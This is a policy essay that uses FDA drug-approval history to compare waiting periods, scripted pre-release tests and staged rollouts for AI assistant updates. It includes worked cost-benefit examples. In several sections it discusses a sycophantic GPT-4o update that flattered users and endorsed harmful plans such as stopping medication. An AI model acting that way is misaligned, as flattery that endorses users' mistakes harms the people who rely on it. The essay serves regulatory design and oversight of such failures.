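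## What a waiting period gains and costs, on three example updates

If a developer can withdraw a faulty update within days, a long test before release prevents less harm. But people who would benefit from a good update still have to wait just as long for it. Since the early 1970s, economists and doctors have been trying to measure how much patients lose by waiting for new drugs.

### The 1962 law and the drug lag

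The 1962 law that ended automatic approval after 60 days also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of this requirement's effect on patients. His method, as Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, treated sales as evidence of a drug's value. If exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe useless new drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors learnt that they didn't work. Peltzman compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that the old system had wasted little money.

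Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. He also estimated that it caused yearly losses of $300–400 million from fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. His estimate of the net loss was $250–350 million a year. Henninger writes in *Drug Lag* that Peltzman found companies had introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after.

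The FDA replied at Senate hearings that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and he objected that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. A senator made the better objection that doctors often prescribed a drug that experts thought they should hardly use. If so, steady sales don't prove that a drug works. User satisfaction is limited as evidence about an AI assistant for the same reason.

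Peltzman's figures also leave out much of the law's safety benefit. Before 1962, a company could give an unapproved drug to patients as an "investigation" with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. Peltzman considered safety separately but found the evidence too thin for a firm estimate, and he suggested that society accept a higher risk of such tragedies in return for faster progress.

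Other critics compared countries. In *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), the pharmacologist Wardell reported his team's study of new drugs in nine areas of medicine. Since 1962, three to four times as many had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many had reached Britain first as the United States first.

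Some of this "drug lag" came from how the FDA worked rather than from the tests the law required. Between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs, and staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had the power to block them. Wardell describes a reviewer who in 1969 stopped a company from testing whether aspirin prevented second heart attacks. Five years later, the government began its own $16 million study of the same question. A testing rule for assistants should therefore never make developers wait for a long review before running a harmless test.

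### Beta blockers, and the one that Britain withdrew

Critics often illustrate the drug lag with beta blockers, heart drugs that can prevent deaths after a heart attack. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 blog post, opens with them and estimates that the delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Henninger's figure is at least 10,000. Out of Control dates the first American approval to 1968, but Henninger says the drugs weren't available in the United States until 1976.

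Wardell gave the same figure of 10,000 lives a year, but as his own estimate for a single drug, practolol, assuming doctors used it optimally. Britain had withdrawn practolol from clinical use in December 1975 because some patients developed a syndrome that could scar the lining of the abdomen. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, examined all 201 reports of this scarring. It appeared an average of 201 weeks after the patient started the drug, and the delay ranged from 26 weeks to more than 11 years.

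Wardell knew about the syndrome and thought the lives saved would far outweigh it. He may have been right about people at high risk of another heart attack. But a 90-day wait would have delayed those benefits without revealing the harm.

The United States learnt of the danger from what happened to British patients. Counting only the benefits of Britain's earlier access leaves out the value of this warning. Staged release deliberately recreates this accidental arrangement by giving a few people the product first, so that everyone else can learn from what happens to them. It works only if somebody acts on the warning. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, conclude that British regulators knowingly let drugs of uncertain safety onto the market but wanted certainty before withdrawing one.

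Regulators also have a reason to delay too much. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Out of Control calls the people who die waiting for a treatment an "invisible graveyard". A delay to an assistant is easier to see, because the developer loses revenue and says so, but nobody notices the people who slowly become dependent on a bad version. A regulator might well be too cautious about assistants, but the companies are biased towards releasing them too early.

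### What faster review was worth

The fees that drug companies have paid the FDA since 1992 let economists measure the value of faster review. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) combined data on drug sales, review times and later drug withdrawals. They estimated that faster review had made consumers $7–20 billion better off and producers $7–11 billion. The gain was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

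They compared this with the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, which they estimated at no more than about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they assumed that the faster reviews were to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. In related work, Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18–31 billion and the harm from reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

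The bound covers only withdrawn drugs, and the FDA usually leaves a dangerous drug on sale with a stronger warning, so the bound is less extreme than it sounds. Carpenter's research on deadlines also suggests that rushing approvals did some harm. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists Vioxx among the drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline. It reports that Carpenter's team rechecked its figures after the agency disputed them, and stood by the result.

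Even so, the benefits of faster review probably exceeded the harm. The 1992 law mainly sped up the FDA's review of the evidence and left the trials in place. For assistants, this supports cutting the time between a test result and a decision, but it provides little evidence about whether to skip the test.

### Stricter for mild diseases, looser for deadly ones

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) argues that a single standard for every drug is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. The paper calculates the best figure as 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

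Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. A regulator can make two mistakes, approving a useless drug with side effects or rejecting a drug that works. They measured the cost of wrongly rejecting a drug by the severity of the disease it treats:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

The formula counts a year with a mild disability as a small fraction of a year of life lost. It puts the harm per patient of rejecting a good drug at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The harm from the side effects of a useless drug is 0.07 whatever the disease. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it does slightly less.

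The model also charges for delay. Each extra patient in each group holds up a good drug a little, at a cost of 0.004% of the loss from rejecting it outright. The researchers then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected cost:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Best number of patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
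| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These figures depend on some generous assumptions. The model assumes every drug has an even chance of working before the trial, and a lower chance would justify a stricter pass mark. It also uses an average severity, so a man with advanced prostate cancer counts the same as one whose tumour will never trouble him. But the general result, that people should accept more risk of a mistake the more they suffer while waiting, is convincing. An update that makes an assistant chattier relieves little suffering, so it justifies less of that risk.

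### A break-even test for an update

The same reasoning gives a simple test of whether a waiting period is worth having. A wait of D days pays if

p × d × h × L > b × D

Here p is the chance that the update has a serious defect, and d is the chance that the test finds it. Without the test, the defect would do harm h each day for L days. The right-hand side is the benefit that users lose by waiting, where b is the loss for each day of delay. Both h and b grow with the number of users, so that number does not affect the answer.

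Nobody has measured these quantities for assistants, so the inputs here are assumptions. Let p be 0.1 and d be 0.5. OpenAI had to withdraw one of the handful of personality updates it made to GPT-4o in a year, so a one-in-ten chance of a serious defect isn't absurd. Suppose D is 30 and the developer would roll the defect back after 4 days. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × h, or 0.2h, and the right side is 30b, so the wait is worthwhile only if h is more than 150 times b. If the defect would go unnoticed for 180 days, the threshold falls to about 3.3 times b.

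The next table gives the ratio of h to b above which a wait pays:

| Days the defect would last | 2-day wait | 7-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 35 | 150 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 20 |
| 180 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

The table assumes that a test finds the same share of defects whatever its length. A longer test may find more, but the extra days should be judged by the extra defects they reveal. Suppose a 7-day test finds 50% of serious defects and a 30-day test finds 60%. The extra 23 days then prevent only another 10% of serious defects. For a defect that would last 180 days, the extra days are worthwhile if h is more than about 13 times b. For one that would last 4 days, h must be more than 575 times b.

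If nobody tests for the defect, d is zero in the formula, so no wait is worthwhile, however severe the defect.

### Harm that remains after a rollback

To count the harm that a rollback can't undo, let I be the lasting harm that a defect does before the developer withdraws it. The condition becomes

p × d × (h × L + I) > b × D

If h is 20 times b in the earlier example of a 30-day wait and a 4-day defect, daily harm alone doesn't justify the wait, because h would have to be 150 times b. The wait is justified if I is more than 520 times b.

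If the update is worth one cent a day to the average user, I has to exceed $5.20 per user for a 30-day wait to be worthwhile. If the defect does lasting damage to one user in 100,000, society would have to value avoiding each case at more than $520,000. For an update worth ten cents a day, the threshold is $5.2 million. A small risk of death or permanent injury can therefore justify delaying a trivial update by a month, but perhaps not a very useful one.

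### Costs of delay that are peculiar to AI

During a waiting period, people keep using the old version with all its faults. *Out of Control* argues that the loss could be enormous, because delaying a frontier model might slow progress across the economy. It also points out that models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a long review would take up much of a model's useful life.

Thirty days is 7–10% of that life. But if every version arrives 30 days late, its replacement does too, and each version stays in use as long as before. Users are therefore permanently a month behind where they would have been, provided that developers can work on the next model while the last one waits. A rule for consumer assistants also needn't stop hospitals or laboratories from using a new model under supervision. Still, a month's delay is a real loss when models are improving quickly, and b should include it.

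Safety fixes also have to wait unless the law exempts them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before a developer's own staff can use a new model, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, but only to respond to a specific incident, and another body would then confirm or revoke the permission. A consumer rule could copy this exemption, and naming the version and the incident would make it harder for a developer to pass off an ordinary update as a safety fix.

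Small firms bear more of the cost. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies after the FDA tightened its rules. If a trial on people costs $500,000, that is half a cent per user for an assistant with 100 million users, and $5 per user for one with 100,000. A threshold based on the number of users deals with most of this problem, and the regulator could pay for the tests of firms just above it. Paying staff during a 30-day wait is still harder for a start-up than for Google, which is another reason to prefer tests that finish quickly.

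The most serious objection is that people may move to untested products. Castro notes that Americans can get foreign open-weight models online whatever Congress does. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that studies of the FDA are incomplete if they ignore patients who, while waiting, turn to unsafe or useless treatments outside the agency's control. If a 30-day wait drove 1% of users to an assistant as harmful as the defective version, the loss would be 0.01 × 30 × h, or 0.3h. That is more than the 0.2h the wait gains when the developer would have removed the defect in four days.

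However, a patient waiting for a new drug may have no treatment, while a person waiting for an update already has the current assistant. Few people will stop using it because a friendlier version is a month late. More might leave for a rival's much better flagship model, but if the rule covers every large company that serves American consumers, that model will have gone through the same tests.

Fixed waits cost little to administer, and they end automatically, so officials can't prolong one to punish a company. A developer also gains nothing by rushing its tests. annawang expects some problems, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents, to be harder to find in a short test. But these advantages matter only if someone uses the wait to look for the right faults.

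### Four rules for the comparison

The formula treats every update alike, so it helps to apply specific rules to specific updates:

- **A 7-day wait.** The developer must test for a week, but chooses the tests and may then release.
- **A 30-day wait.** The same, for a month.
- **Gating evidence with no fixed wait.** The update must pass the four scripted tests proposed earlier, which take an outside tester about two days. The trial of loneliness and dependence runs after release. Giving the regulator five working days to check the testing would add about a week.
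- **Staged release with a stopping boundary.** The developer follows the earlier schedule of ten days at 1% of users and ten days at 10%, then releases the update to nearly everyone. After 90 days it surveys users of the new version and a small control group still on the old one.

Staged release still delays an update for almost all users, because 90% wait 20 days and another 9% wait ten. The average wait is about 19 days, which is a long delay for an update that turns out to be harmless.

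### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

With each rule starting on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI was ready to release the flattering version, a 7-day wait would have moved the release to 1 May. OpenAI already liked its test results and had no launch test for sycophancy. It may already have tested the version for a week. The same version would most likely have reached the same people a week later, with up to 290 million user-weeks of exposure.

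A 30-day wait could have led to the same result on 24 May. Suppose users approve of 80% of the old version's answers, and the flattering version scores 0.8 percentage points higher, as in the earlier example. The company collects 10,000 ratings of each version a day and rejects the update only if its approval rating is lower than the old version's. Rejecting the update would be the right decision, but a longer test makes that less likely. The chance of rejection is about 8% after one day, about one in 11,000 after seven days, and practically zero after 30 days.

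The wait might still have helped in other ways. Users in the test group could have tired of the praise, or somebody at OpenAI could have read enough of their conversations to become alarmed. But the rule wouldn't have required anyone to look for problems, or required managers to act on what they heard.

Gating evidence would very probably have stopped the update within two days, before any user received it. Even if the update had raised the rate of endorsed mistakes only from 8% to 11%, it would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing the scripted test. This conclusion benefits from hindsight, because it assumes that somebody would have put sycophancy on the list of faults to test for before April 2025. That is plausible, since OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour. But an update with an unlisted fault would have passed the same tests and reached everyone almost immediately.

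Staged release would have given the update to 5 million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Suppose the updated assistant endorsed plans to stop a medicine for 25 in every 100,000 users a week, up from 20. With 5 million users, the developer would probably have seen the count cross the stopping boundary by the second day and restored the old version by the fourth. The exposure would have been about 2.9 million user-weeks, or 1% of the upper estimate for the real release. Staged release also depends on choosing the right measure, because the update would have passed every stage if the boundary had applied only to approval ratings.

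### A new flagship model

A new flagship model may have several faults at once. Suppose an assistant with 100 million users switches to a model that misses signs of danger in 4% of conversations with suicidal users, up from 2% with the old one. Its better memory will also eventually make 1% of users dependent on the assistant, at the pace assumed earlier.

If 0.15% of users have such a conversation each week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a full release would cause about 3,000 more missed warnings a week. The scripted tests would almost certainly catch the problem in two days. Staged release would probably catch it within about five days, and the developer could restore the old model within a week, after at most 30 extra missed warnings. Under a fixed wait, the result depends on the developer's own tests. OpenAI already tests how its models answer questions about suicide, and those tests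 take far less than a week.

Dependence is much harder to catch. Neither a 7-day nor a 30-day wait would reveal it, because nobody becomes dependent in the first 30 days, and the scripted tests would miss it too. Without a later study, a million people could become dependent before anyone measured the problem. If a trial began on the day of a full release, about 575,000 people would be dependent when the result came in on day 104, as in the fast-lane example. The staged release would reduce that number to about 466,000, because most users would start later.

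Finishing the trial before release delays the flagship by an average of 85 days more than staged release does, and users lose an average of 8.5 billion days of use. If one flagship in ten has this fault and the trial always finds it, the delay prevents an average of 46,600 cases of dependence, or one case for about every 183,000 days of use lost.

If the new model is worth only a cent a day more than the old one, waiting costs about $1,800 per case and looks sensible. If it is worth a dollar a day more, waiting costs $183,000 per case, and whether to wait depends on how bad dependence is and how long it lasts. A developer could avoid most of this dilemma by releasing the flagship with the old memory feature and giving the new feature only to people in the trial, so that the model's other benefits aren't delayed.

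### An urgent fix to crisis responses

Suppose the current version of the same assistant handles 8% of conversations with suicidal users badly, and a fix would halve that. Halving is a modest assumption, since OpenAI's October 2025 update reduced poor responses by 65–80%. If 150,000 such users each have one conversation a week, the fix would prevent 6,000 bad responses a week, or about 860 a day.

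A 7-day wait would therefore lead to 6,000 bad responses, a 30-day wait to about 25,700, and two days of scripted tests to about 1,700. Staged release would lead to about 16,200, more than the 7-day wait, because it gives most distressed users the old version for 20 days. A developer could shorten the stages, but releasing the fix first and testing it straight afterwards would be better.

Releasing the fix first is risky because it might be faulty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it doubles the rate of bad responses to 16%, and that the developer needs two days to discover this and a third to undo it. Releasing first then causes an average of about 510 extra bad responses. Waiting two days for the test causes an average of about 1,540, because there is a 90% chance that the fix would have helped. Releasing first is better unless the chance of a faulty fix is above 25%. A scripted test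 by the developer, taking an hour or two, would reduce the risk further.

The next table puts the results side by side. The figures for the crisis fix assume that it works.

| Rule | Average delay to a harmless update | GPT-4o update | Dependence caused by the flagship | Crisis fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day wait | 7 days | Probably passes; up to 290 million user-weeks | Not caught; 1 million people eventually | 6,000 more bad responses |
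| 30-day wait | 30 days | Could pass; up to 290 million user-weeks | Not caught; 1 million people eventually | 25,700 more |
| Gating evidence | 2 days | Fails before release | Caught on day 104 after release; 575,000 people | 1,700 more |
| Staged release | 19 days | Stopped by day 4; 2.9 million user-weeks | Caught on day 104; 466,000 people | 16,200 more |

On these assumptions, the 30-day wait delays a good update the most and still depends on luck to stop a bad one. Gating evidence gives the most protection for its delay against any harm that a script can measure. Staged release is worth its 19 days mainly when an update could have faults that the scripts miss. A law could therefore require both gating evidence and staged release for a flagship model or a new personality, and let a routine prompt edit go to everyone once it has passed its short test.
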